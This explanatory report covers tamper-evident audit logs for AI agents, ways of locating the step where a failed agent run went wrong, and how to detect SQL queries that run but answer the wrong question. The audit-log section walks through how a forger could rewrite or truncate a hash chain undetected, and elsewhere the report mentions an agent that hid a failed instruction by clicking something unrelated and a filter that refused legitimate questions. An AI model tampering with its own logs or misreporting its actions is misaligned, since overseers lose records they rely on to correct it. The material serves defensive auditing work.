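*Agent Audit Trail* is a proposed log format that makes later edits detectable. In it, Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, has each record store a hash of the one before:

$$p_N = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{JCS}(r_{N-1})\big)$$

Here $r_{N-1}$ is the complete previous record and $p_N$ is the hash stored in record $N$. SHA-256 is a standard hash function. JCS is a rule for writing a record in one fixed form, so that changes in spacing or field order don't change the hash. The first record stores no hash because it has no predecessor. Because $r_{N-1}$ includes its own stored hash, $p_{N-1}$, each hash depends on all earlier records.

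A simplified chain for the refund run has three records. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| Record | Content | Stored hash of the previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dictionary entry: "delay" is in days | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Query with delay > 10; 412 rows | 7c1e | a95b |
| 3 | 412 refunds paid | a95b | 20d4 |

Suppose the employee who should have updated the dictionary changes "days" to "hours" in record 1, so that the agent appears to have misread a correct entry. The edit changes the hash of record 1 to, say, e03a. Record 2 still stores the original hash, 7c1e, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find that the two don't match.

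A careful forger would also put e03a into record 2. That changes the hash of record 2, so the forger has to correct record 3 as well. Record 3 is the last, so no later record holds its old hash. The forged chain passes every check, and a program could produce it in a fraction of a second. The forger could also delete record 3 and leave a valid chain of two. Only a copy of the original final hash, 20d4, kept out of the forger's reach would expose either change. Sharif therefore ends each session with a closing record that gives the number of records and one hash computed from all the stored hashes, and recommends keeping that hash in a separate system.

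To protect privacy, the format requires audit records to store only hashes of inputs and outputs. This is a drawback for investigators because the retailer would have to keep the query from step 2 elsewhere and use the hash to check that copy. If the copy were lost, an investigator could still hash a guess at the query and compare it with the stored hash, but only an exact guess would match.

The log also needs an exception for records that the law requires the retailer to erase. Sharif replaces such a record's content with a notice of deletion and keeps the original hash, so that a checker can accept the break. The employee in the example might erase record 1 in this way and cite privacy. An investigator would see the deletion and the stated reason, but could no longer read the record.

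### Signatures and copies held elsewhere

A digital signature makes forgery harder. The program that writes a record signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A forger without the private key can recompute the hashes but cannot produce valid signatures for the changed records.

If the agent's own software writes and signs the log, anyone who controls that software can sign a false version. For agents with stronger forms of identity, Sharif recommends a separate recorder with its own signing key, such as a gateway that all tool calls pass through. As Sharif argues, the recorder program itself has no incentive to omit or alter anything, but the retailer that runs it may want to hide an embarrassing failure from its customers or a court.

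If another organisation holds a copy of the final hash, the log is also protected against tampering by the retailer. Kühlewind and Birkholz use a transparency log, a public or shared list to which its operator can only add entries. It issues a receipt for each entry, after which nobody can credibly deny that the record existed in that form. Changes made before the receipt is issued cannot be detected. If the retailer sends out its hashes at midnight, someone who edits the 10:14 run at 11:00 that morning and recomputes the chain will not be caught.

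*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses a Merkle tree instead of a chain. The program hashes the log entries, combines the hashes in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one hash is left. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000, it supplies 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, 448 bytes in all. With a chain, the checker would have to go through the records one by one. The retailer could use the tree to prove a single refund to one customer without handing over the other 411.

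In Zhang's tests, an untrusted agent could not alter the log through the program that kept it. But Zhang concedes that someone with full control of the computer could stop that program, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree. As with a chain, detecting this requires a copy of the final hash that was made earlier and stored elsewhere.

At best, these methods prove that nobody has changed the records since the outside copy was made. They do not prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Record 1, for example, gives the wrong unit for "delay" even if nobody has altered it. The methods also cannot prove that the log was complete, because an action that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain. Comparing the log with the payment system's log is a better way to check for missing actions.

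A record written after a payment can't show that anyone checked the payment beforehand. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif requires a record of the authorisation decision before any action that moves money, and expects a second record of the result afterwards. The label "before" is still the recorder's own claim, but a timestamp from an outside authority would support it if it were earlier than the payment system's timestamp for the payment.

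### Proposals without a standard

Both designs are drafts, not standards, submitted by individuals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif published the first version of *Agent Audit Trail* in March 2026 and a second in August, which expires on 19 February 2027. Sharif gives the document's intended status as "Standards Track", but the IETF's page for the March version lists no intended status and describes such drafts as work in progress. Kühlewind and Birkholz intend their draft only to be informational, and it expires on 11 March 2027.

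Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco included a session on agent delegation and traceability. It was a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF holds to find out whether there is enough interest in a topic to begin formal work.

In the United States, NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February. The initiative supports industry-led standards, community-developed protocols, and research into agent authentication and identity, and its guidelines will be voluntary. A related NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST took comments on the paper until 2 April and asked about auditing and non-repudiation (preventing a party from later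 denying an action).

By November NIST had released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, but its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described the project as potential. (The page uses "SI", for superintelligence, because of a September executive order on terminology, which Giella (2026) describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.) Work continues, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a NIST series on agent identity, appeared in October.

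*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), also lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure. Until such standards exist, a retailer that wants its payment provider to log the agent, the user and the request number has to agree on those fields directly with the provider.

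## Finding the step at which a failed run went wrong

An investigator with a trustworthy log of the refund run can read its four steps in a minute and judge which one caused the loss. That is impractical for a run of several hundred steps, or for a company whose agents fail many times a day. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to read the logs and find the step that caused the failure, a task they call failure attribution. The methods start with a run already known to have failed. The best current ones identify the right step in about half of short runs and fewer than a third of long ones, measured against answers from people who often disagree with each other.

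### What counts as the decisive step

Take a failed run of $n$ steps, $\tau = (s_1, \ldots, s_n)$. A component $a_t$ takes step $t$. A component is a part of the system that makes its own decisions, such as a planner, a web-browsing agent or a checker, and many of the systems in this research are teams of agents. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Now replace the action at step $t$ with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the run continue to a new end. Call the result $\tau^{(t)}$. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction rescues the run,

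$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 1\},$$

and the responsible component is the one that took it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, give the definition in this form. A method that outputs a step $\hat{t}$ scores a hit if $\hat{t} = t^*$. Naming the component is easier, because one component usually takes many steps.

The definition refers to a run that never took place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that several well-known methods only estimate how that run would have ended, by reading the log, and that even a replay from a saved state may not continue as the original run did.

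Other definitions are in use, and three of them each give a different step for the invented refund run. This comparison assumes that the retailer's standing instructions require the agent to include delivery dates in any query that selects customers for payment, so that it can check the result.

| Definition | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest error that nobody repaired | 1 | The false unit enters the run with the dictionary entry |
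| Missed check | 2 | The query leaves out the delivery dates that would have exposed the error |
| Last point of possible recovery | 3 | Until the agent sends the refund orders, it can still stop |

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) defines the point of failure as the earliest error, excluding errors that a later step repaired and steps that only pass an error on. If one agent faithfully carries out another's faulty instruction, the instruction counts as the error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) defines it as the point at which failure became inevitable, which can be a missed check. In the paper's example, an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier, whose job is to catch such errors, lets it pass. The paper identifies the verifier's step as the point of failure because the system could still have recovered until then. Under the rule in *LongRCA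 Bench*, it would be the step at which the agent invented the fact.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) separately marks the decisive error, the point after which the run can no longer recover, and the first visible sign of trouble, rather than choosing a single step. In one of its runs, a coding agent makes the decisive error at step 4, but no sign of it appears until a verification step exposes it at step 14.

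Even "earliest error" is ambiguous about whether a tool return can count as one. Jin and colleagues consider only the model's own actions. Under that rule, step 1 of the refund run is excluded because looking up the column was correct, and the filter in step 2 becomes decisive. When the annotators for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) could blame either the agent's reasoning or an uninformative tool return, they discussed the run until they agreed. They also labelled a set of contributing steps instead of a single one, which suits runs where several mistakes combine to cause the failure.

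### Three ways of reading a log

The first benchmark for the task, Who&When, appeared in 2025 and contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of them, and people designed the system behind the other 58. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average length of 9 steps for the first group and 29 for the second. Several annotators read each log independently and then settled their differences by discussion.

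The benchmark came with three ways of having a model read a log:

- All at once: the model receives the whole log and names the step.
- Step by step: the model receives the log up to step 1 and says whether that step contains the decisive error, then the log up to step 2, and so on until it says yes.
- Binary search: the model says which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

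For a log of 100 equally long steps, reading all at once takes one call. Going step by step can take 100 calls and 5,050 steps of reading, because each call repeats the earlier log. Binary search needs about seven calls and fewer than 200 steps of reading, but it cannot recover from choosing the wrong half. On the refund run, it would first choose between steps 1–2 and steps 3–4. A model might choose steps 3–4 because the money moves there, and it could then never return to the dictionary. A model going step by step would see a sensible lookup followed by a filter consistent with it, and might flag neither.

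Early results were poor. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found the labelled step in at most 22% of the short runs and 14% of the longer ones with these three methods. Part of the problem was the prompt. In *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), numbering the steps in the log and adding a short reminder of the annotators' guidance raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the longer runs from 6% to 24% when it read the whole log at once.

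Better models also helped. Zheng and colleagues simply asked several commercial models from 2026 to identify the step where each run went wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on the short runs, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the longer ones, at 39.3%.

No reading method is best in every setting. The next table shows the percentage of runs in which each method found the exact step, using results from Chen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). *DeFA* tested the three methods on Who&When with the model GLM-5.2.

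| Method | Who&When (Deng and colleagues) | TraceElephant (Chen and colleagues) | LongRCA (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.9 | 28.1 | 7.6 |
| Step by step | 27.2 | 16.7 | 5.3 |
| Binary search | 31.5 | 12.9 | 3.4 |

The methods rank in the opposite order on Who&When from the other two. But many of the wrong answers on Who&When were close to the labelled step. When Deng and colleagues also accepted the step before or after it, reading the whole log at once scored 46.7%, slightly more than binary search. An investigator using such a tool should therefore also read the steps next to the one it identifies.

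### What full logs add

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they read. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause of the failure from these logs. In April 2026 they published TraceElephant, a benchmark with complete logs.

They built it by running three systems on general assistant tasks and software repairs while a program between the agents and the language model copied every request and response. Of 380 runs, 220 failed. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 85 of the failures, and Magentic-One, a team with fixed roles, produced 91. The other 44 came from SWE-agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use parts count as separate components.

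Experts labelled the failed runs independently, then settled uncertain cases together. Their initial agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. Even with complete logs, the experts found the step harder to identify than the component.

The most accurate method overall, among those that only read the log, used an agent that could browse the log and look up fields as needed. When Chen and colleagues also gave the agent the correct answer to the task, it identified the component at fault in 65.9% of runs and the step where the run went wrong in 30.3%. Without the answer, which an investigator may not have, the figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%.

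| What the log contained | Right component (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66 | 30 |
| No metadata (the list of agents, their prompts and tools, the system's design) | 57 | 23 |
| No inputs to each step | 56 | 19 |
| Neither | 54 | 17 |

Chen and colleagues describe the difference between the last row and the first as a 76% improvement in finding the step, or 13 percentage points in absolute terms. Most of the improvement comes from the inputs. In the refund run, for example, a reader whose log lacked the dictionary entry would take the filter of 10 for the agent's own careless assumption and blame step 2 without considering step 1. This is another reason to store complete inputs.

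TraceElephant also includes the software needed to re-run the systems. In one test, the method proposed suspect steps from the log, then re-ran the system from those steps with changes to test those suspicions. Its accuracy rose to 66.7% for the component and 33.3% for the step, the latter an increase from 67 to 73 correct runs out of 220. The gain was small, probably because re-running the system can rule out a wrong suspect but cannot help if the right step was never proposed.

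### Methods from late 2026

In DeFA, which Deng and colleagues published in October, a language model first links each step of a run to the earlier steps whose instructions or results it used. It then lists steps that may have violated the task's requirements, traces where their content came from and how later steps used it, and compares these candidates.

In one Who&When run, a browsing agent retrieves a ranking of films at step 12, an assistant compares it with another ranking at step 16, and step 19 gives the number of films in both as five instead of six. The table from step 12 contains the missing film, so DeFA identifies step 16 as the error, as the annotators did. With its best model, DeFA found the labelled step in 52.7% of Who&When runs, compared with 43.5% for the strongest competitor. On the refund run, the same procedure could link the 412 payments to the filter and the filter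 to the dictionary entry, but nothing would lead it to flag the entry, because the error there is silent.

Other methods use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading the log, instead of what it writes about the log. Jin and colleagues' ReCast collects the activations for each step and trains a small network to separate decisive steps from the rest, partly by how far a step differs from the average step of a successful run. Trained on 1,044 successful and 1,496 failed runs, it beat the strongest competitor by 5.65 percentage points on the short Who&When runs and by 9.19 on the longer ones.

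Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues try to do without labelled steps. Their method, SOAP, takes a collection of failed runs and finds directions in the activations that ordinary steps tend to share. A step that fits them poorly gets a high error score $S(s_i)$. The steps that look worst are often consequences, however. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, and the following steps are spent on conspicuous attempts to recover. SOAP therefore passes some of the later steps' scores back to the step they depend on:

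$$\tilde{S}(s_i) = S(s_i) + \gamma B_i.$$

Here $B_i$ is the average error score of the later steps, each weighted by the model's attention to step $i$ while reading it, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much $B_i$ counts. SOAP selects the step with the highest total as the one where the run went wrong. It selected the correct step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs and 34.5% of the longer ones. Computing the scores required no labels, but the researchers used labelled steps from a fifth of the runs to choose $\gamma$ and other settings. A company with no labelled runs would have to guess those settings.

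Zheng and colleagues asked whether models fail at this task because they lack the necessary information or because they do not use it when they answer. They took seven small open models and trained a linear probe on each, a simple formula that gives every step a score

$$s(x) = w^\top \hat{x} + b$$

from its standardised activations $\hat{x}$. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from labelled runs, and the highest-scoring step is the prediction. For the largest of the models, Qwen 7B, the best of three prompts found the labelled step in 14.3% of the short runs, and the probe found it in 47.6%. The researchers conclude that the models encode more about the failure than their answers reveal.

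They then tried to use that information with a technique called grafting. Transformer models contain many attention heads, small units that pass information between positions in a text. Some heads attend mainly to the decisive step, and others strongly influence the answer. Grafting feeds the first group's choice into the second. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2%, so its original answers had left out some usable information.

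The probe result is weaker evidence than it looks because a probe trained on labelled runs can learn regularities of the benchmark, such as where the labelled steps tend to fall in a run, while the prompted model has seen no labels. The probes also scored lower than the best commercial models prompted with a plain question, so a strong model is still the practical choice for an investigator.

### Why the scores are not comparable

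The table lists the best scores, in percent, for finding the exact step. It includes *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method from November that learns from labelled runs which words and text fragments mark the decisive step.

| Method | Who&When | TraceElephant | Injected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question to a commercial model (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4 short, 39.3 longer | – | – |
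| SOAP (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 47.6 short, 34.5 longer | 35.7 and 23.2 on two of its systems | – |
| DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | 52.7 overall | – | 80.3 |
| RecordRoute (Duan and colleagues) | 37.5 on 126 runs | 27.1 | 90.9 |

These figures come from tests run under different conditions, so they do not form a ranking. Deng and colleagues scored DeFA on all 184 runs of Who&When, while Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used half of them. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for the longer runs are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, where a single run changes the score by 3.6 percentage points. RecordRoute learned from labelled examples from each benchmark, while DeFA had none. SOAP was not given the correct answer to the task, which some other tests supply. TraceElephant also defines the step to be found differently from Who&When, because of its rule about missed checks.

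The last column is the most misleading. Its runs come from *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 deliberately produced failures. Each was made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error, so the step at which it went wrong is already known. RecordRoute finds that step in nine runs out of ten, but in only about one out of four of TraceElephant's natural failures.

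Some of this gap is due to length. The injected runs average 7.5 steps, so a random guess scores 31% by Duan and colleagues' calculation, compared with 9% on TraceElephant. Inserted errors may also be recognizable by their form. RecordRoute still scored 86.8% when Duan and colleagues hid the content words, which suggests that it did not depend on understanding the mistake. On agent systems absent from its training data, its overall accuracy was 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% from always naming the last step, so a company has little reason to expect 90% on its own logs.

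The faulty step is harder still to find in long runs that failed naturally. Zhang and colleagues' LongRCA contains 1,140 such runs, with an average of 156 steps. One resembles the refund run: a travel agent took a nightly price for the total price of two nights, and later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but missed this one. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method found the faulty step in 13.2% of runs. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which retrieves suspicious records and compares them with earlier instructions, found it in 24.1%. With stronger models, their method reached 31.5% on a sample of 200 runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists attribution in long runs among the field's open problems.

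Methods are reducing token use faster than they are reducing error. *CoLFA* (2026), another method from November, slightly improved on the most accurate competitors on Who&When and LongRCA while using 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

### Ambiguous labels or weak methods

A low score can come from errors in the method or in the labels it is scored against. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tanjim et al., 2026) attributes low scores mostly to the benchmarks. Three experts read 289 failed runs and marked every step that helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts a program as the first step.

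They then had models read each log three times, with steps ranked by how often a model named them. The nDCG score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the steps that most experts marked are near the top of the ranking. On the longer runs, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that earlier findings of poor performance reflect flawed benchmarks rather than a lack of ability.

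That conclusion goes too far, because a score of 0.44, though well below 1, is also well above chance. The experts disagreed partly because they could mark as many steps as they liked and were not told to look for the earliest error or a missed check. People who apply a single definition of where a run went wrong may agree more often.

Ma and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They reviewed 29 runs from Who&When and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In five, the fault lay between two agents: in one run, a coordinator told a browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers could find no clear error at the labelled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

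| Model | 15 runs with clear labels | 14 runs with uncertain labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7% |

The results depend heavily on the labels. The newer model did better than the older one where the label was clear and worse where it was not, as expected if some of the uncertain labels are wrong. But the numbers are tiny, since 7% of 14 runs is one run. The researchers also began to doubt the labels while comparing them with the models' answers, and seeing those answers may have influenced how they sorted the runs. Wrong labels can't account for GPT-5 still missing nearly half of the clear cases.

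Annotator agreement in LongRCA gives a rough estimate of how well a person would do. Two annotators labelling the same run chose exactly the same step in 40.3% of cases and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. If each run has one right answer and annotators rarely make the same mistake, each must be right about 63% of the time, because 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. The best method's 24.1% is far lower, even though Zhang and colleagues had experts resolve the disagreements and removed runs that remained ambiguous. So weak methods account for much of the shortfall on long runs, though ambiguous labels will eventually limit how well better methods can score.

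When given the whole log at once, the same three models found the faulty step in 68% to 72% of Deng and colleagues' sample of injected failures, compared with 15% to 18% of Who&When runs. This difference fits both explanations, since it could come from labels that are known with certainty or from shorter runs with a single conspicuous error.

People agree much more about what kind of failure occurred than about which step caused it, so an investigator can be more confident about the kind. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators attributed failures on a software benchmark to categories such as a mistake by the agent or a defect in the task. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.929, where 1 is perfect. The best automated judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833.

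A shortlist of likely steps is safer than a single answer, at least in short runs. RecordRoute's first choice was right in 37.5% of the 126 Who&When runs, but the right step was among its first three choices in 77.8%. In LongRCA's long runs, the best method reached only 37.4% even when any answer within five steps of the right one counted as correct.

A shortlist may also be more accurate than a single step, because Ma and colleagues found that several different corrections could each make the same failed run succeed. In the refund run, a corrected dictionary entry, a filter of 240 or a limit on the number of refunds could each have prevented most or all of the loss. Only the corrected entry would also keep the next agent that looks up "delay" from making the same mistake.

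## Detecting database queries that run but answer the wrong question

The refund agent erred because its dictionary was outdated, but an agent with accurate documentation and sound data can still write a query that doesn't match the request. The database returns rows as usual, so the error is silent. A good log records both the request and the query, so it usually contains evidence of the mismatch, but someone still has to notice it.

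### From a question to a query

The program around the agent gives the model the question and the schema, which lists the database's tables and columns. The model writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and the program sends it to the database. The database parses the query and checks that the tables and columns exist and that the data types fit, so a query with a misspelt column name fails at once. But the database never receives the question, so it can't check whether the query answers it. It will run a query that keeps the wrong rows, joins two tables on the wrong column, groups by the wrong field, or computes the wrong aggregate (a calculation over many rows, such as a count).

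*TAHOE* (Chen, Song and Li, 2026) distinguishes syntax errors, where the database rejects the query, from semantic errors, where the query runs but returns the wrong data. With hints drawn from earlier mistakes, all of GPT-5.5's queries passed the syntax check, but only 79% returned the right data. The hints came from the same 113 questions used in the test, so the figure for new questions is probably lower.

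A small invented table shows how easily this happens. Every value in it is correct.

| delivery_id | customer_id | days_late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 12 |
| 2 | 71 | 15 |
| 3 | 84 | 11 |
| 4 | 90 | 3 |

Suppose the question is how many customers had a delivery more than 10 days late. Both of these queries are valid:

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM deliveries WHERE days_late > 10` | 3 |
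| `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM deliveries WHERE days_late > 10` | 2 |

The first query counts deliveries and the second counts customers, so the answer is 2. But an incorrect query can also return the correct result. If the second query had used `days_late >= 10`, it would still have returned 2, because no delivery in the table was exactly 10 days late, but it could return the wrong count if such a delivery were added.

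### Retry loops repair only what fails

Many agents have a retry loop, which sends the database's error message back to the model and asks for a new query. If the query runs, there is no error message to send. Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, measured the errors that such a loop misses. They built an agent for a database of 8.6 million Chicago crime reports, using the open model gpt-oss-120b, and wrote 96 test questions with reference queries. Before running a query, the agent had the database plan it without executing it. If planning failed, the model received the error message and could try again, for a total of up to three attempts.

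The loop repaired all 160 queries that failed the first check, so every query the agent produced ran. But four to six questions per run still got a wrong result. For example, one question asked how many districts had reported a crime in each year, and the agent gave a single overall figure. "Repaired" means only that the new query ran, and Rao and colleagues do not report how many of the 160 returned the right data.

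Rao and colleagues also tested a simpler agent without the loop. With detailed instructions in the prompt, it answered 92.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 86.8% for the full agent. The full agent also had a keyword filter that refused eight legitimate questions in every run, so its lower score is not evidence against retrying.

The ALeRCE system, which lets astronomers query a database of 25 tables in plain language, has the same limitation. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on it, giving each model one chance to correct any query that failed or took more than two minutes. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote simple queries directly, self-correction raised the share that returned exactly the right rows from 84% to 94%, but it did not correct semantic errors. With the best method, which planned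 harder queries in steps, the same model got the rows right for 97% of simple queries, 44% of medium ones and 59% of hard ones. The test set had only ten medium and ten hard questions, too few to show which group was more difficult for the model, but accuracy on both was much lower than on simple queries.

On the medium questions, the model chose the right columns 72% of the time, far more often than it got the right rows. Estévez and colleagues explain that choosing columns mostly requires matching names, whereas getting the rows right requires every join and filter to be correct.

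### Which parts of a query go wrong

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had four models specialised in SQL answer 508 questions from Spider-Realistic, a public benchmark. They ran each answer and the benchmark's reference query on the database supplied with the question, and then on dozens of artificial versions of it with different contents. An answer passed only if its results matched the reference query's on every database. An AI reviewer examined the 742 distinct answers that failed and labelled 288 of them as semantic errors.

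The "hidden" column counts the errors that still gave the same result as the reference query on the supplied database. The examples are invented and refer to the retailer.

| Faulty part | Errors | Hidden | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 129 | 24 | Includes orders exactly 10 days late when the rule is more than 10 |
| Join | 44 | 3 | Matches customers to orders by the wrong number |
| Aggregate | 31 | 4 | Counts orders instead of customers |
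| Grouping | 30 | 24 | Groups by name and merges two customers called Ana Silva |
| Set operation | 26 | 4 | Finds customers with a late order or a complaint instead of both |
| Order or limit | 19 | 0 | Returns one of two orders tied for the longest delay |
| Choice of columns | 9 | 6 | Returns order numbers when asked for names |

Filters account for 45% of the errors, so an investigator should read the filter first. But most of the wrong filters changed the result on the supplied database, while 24 of the 30 wrong groupings did not. Grouping by customer name, for example, gives the right result unless two customers share a name. Comparing the agent's result with a correct query's may therefore miss a grouping error that a careful reading of the agent's query would find.

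An AI labeled each case in two separate passes and settled disagreements in a third. Human experts judged the answers of two of the four models and found about 37% of the rejected answers wrong, close to the AI's 35% across all four. This supports the overall number of errors but not the division into types, which no human checked.

### Faults in the reference queries

The AI reviewer blamed the model's query in only 39% of the 742 rejected cases. In another 213 cases it suspected an error in the reference query, and in 184 it found the question ambiguous. One question asked for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searched for "timmothy" and "ward" in lower case and found nothing, while the model's query returned the number. Another question asked which car model saves the most gasoline. The database stores miles per gallon as text, so the reference query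 sorted the values alphabetically and picked the wrong car.

Two SQL experts checked a sample without knowing which questions the AI had flagged. They found defective reference queries in 54.8% of the flagged questions and 20.0% of the other questions the AI had examined. From these results, Liu, Qiao and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of all 508 reference queries are defective (interval 12.2% to 22.8%). Both experts work in the same laboratory as the researchers and knew the hypothesis, so a check by outsiders would be useful.

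Other benchmarks have similar faults. In *GBV-SQL* (2025), three graduate students found errors in over 30% of a sample from BIRD, a widely used benchmark. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) also found widespread errors in BIRD.

Measured error rates can therefore be too high or too low. A defective reference query makes a correct answer count as wrong, but if the model makes the same mistake, its wrong answer can count as correct. The experts judged that 15% to 18% of the answers that had passed the strict test were wrong. The Chicago figures are also uncertain because a language model decided whether results that differed from the reference were equivalent to it. It accepted 459 of 676 such results, and nobody audited its decisions. The figure of four to six wrong results per run is therefore an estimate, though the examples leave little doubt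 that such errors occurred.

### What a log reader can check

Someone investigating a live system has no reference query. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a tool that can report to a model that its query returned no rows where three were expected, but only if someone has already written the correct query. Without one, the tool uses less precise plausibility checks. The investigator can still use a log to make four comparisons that need no reference query.

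The most useful comparison is between the query and the request. The investigator lists every condition in the request, finds the part of the query that implements it, and then looks for parts of the query that nobody asked for. In the invented table of deliveries, this immediately exposes the problem with `COUNT(*)`, because the request mentions customers and nothing in the query refers to them. If the request has two reasonable readings, the investigator can tell which one the agent chose, but has to ask the requester which one they meant.

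Row counts are quicker to check. A question that begins "how many" should usually produce one number, and a list of hundreds of rows means the query did something else. In *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026), a second model looks for such contradictions by reading the question, the query and the first few rows of the result. It has instructions to be lenient, and a wrong filter that returns plausible rows would probably pass.

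Counts can also reveal a filter that removes nothing. When asked for districts without any homicides, the Chicago agent found 23, while the reference query found 4. The database lists 23 districts in total, so the agent had probably returned all of them.

The investigator should also compare the rows the model saw with the rows the database returned. The part of the Chicago agent that wrote the final answer received only the first ten rows, although the reference results had as many as 77. An answer about a longer list would therefore be based on only part of it, even if the query was correct. The investigator would miss this problem if the log recorded only the full result.

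The last comparison is between the final answer and the query's result. In the Chicago tests, one query returned 2,158,897 arrests and the answer gave 2,158,806. Rao and colleagues examined 849 answers that should have repeated a single number of at least 1,000, and only 399 (47%) repeated it exactly. About a fifth of the answers were exact until partway through the tests, after which all 289 were, although nobody had changed the agent's code. Rao and colleagues suggest that the company hosting the model may have changed how it ran, but they couldn't confirm this. An investigator who later replayed one of the early runs might get an exact answer and wrongly conclude that the original error had come from somewhere else.

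A simple program can check whether every number in an answer appears in the query result, as Rao and colleagues propose. It would have caught the wrong arrest figure. It would also wrongly flag correct percentages that the model had calculated from the rows, and it would miss a correct number with a wrong description, such as "3 customers" for three deliveries.

### Combining weak signals

Checking every query by hand is impractical when an agent writes thousands a day. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automates part of this work by combining 14 warning signals. Nine come mostly from the database and its structure, and five from a language model given the question and the query.

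Their running example asks how many women opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The generated query returned 0, and the correct answer was 26. The query searched for "jesenik" in lower case, used "Female" where the database stores "F", and joined client numbers to account numbers, which are unrelated. Several signals respond to these mistakes:

- An empty-filter signal runs each condition separately and reports any that matches no rows.
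- An abnormal-result signal reports an empty result or a column containing only zeros or missing values.
- A join signal reports a join between columns that the schema does not connect.
- An evidence signal asks the model whether the query contradicts the documentation, which in this case gives "F" as the code for women.

Correcting only the two filters would have changed the answer from 0 to 23, which looks much more believable but is still wrong because of the join.

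Any one signal can be mistaken, since an empty result is sometimes the right answer. SQLens therefore treats each signal $s$ as a vote on query $q$:

$$\lambda_s(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the signal flags at least one part of the query} \\ -1 & \text{if it flags nothing} \end{cases}$$

Three further voters output 0, for "probably correct", when no signal flags anything, when no database signal does, and when no model signal does. If $\Lambda$ stands for the votes and $Y$ for the unknown truth about whether the query is correct, SQLens chooses the parameters

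$$\theta_{opt} = \arg\min_{\theta} -\log \sum_{Y} p_{\theta}(\Lambda, Y).$$

It looks for the reliabilities that make the observed votes most probable. It sums over both possible values of $Y$, so nobody has to supply correct answers. The fitted model gives each query a probability of being wrong, and SQLens trains a classifier on those probabilities. This approach is called weak supervision.

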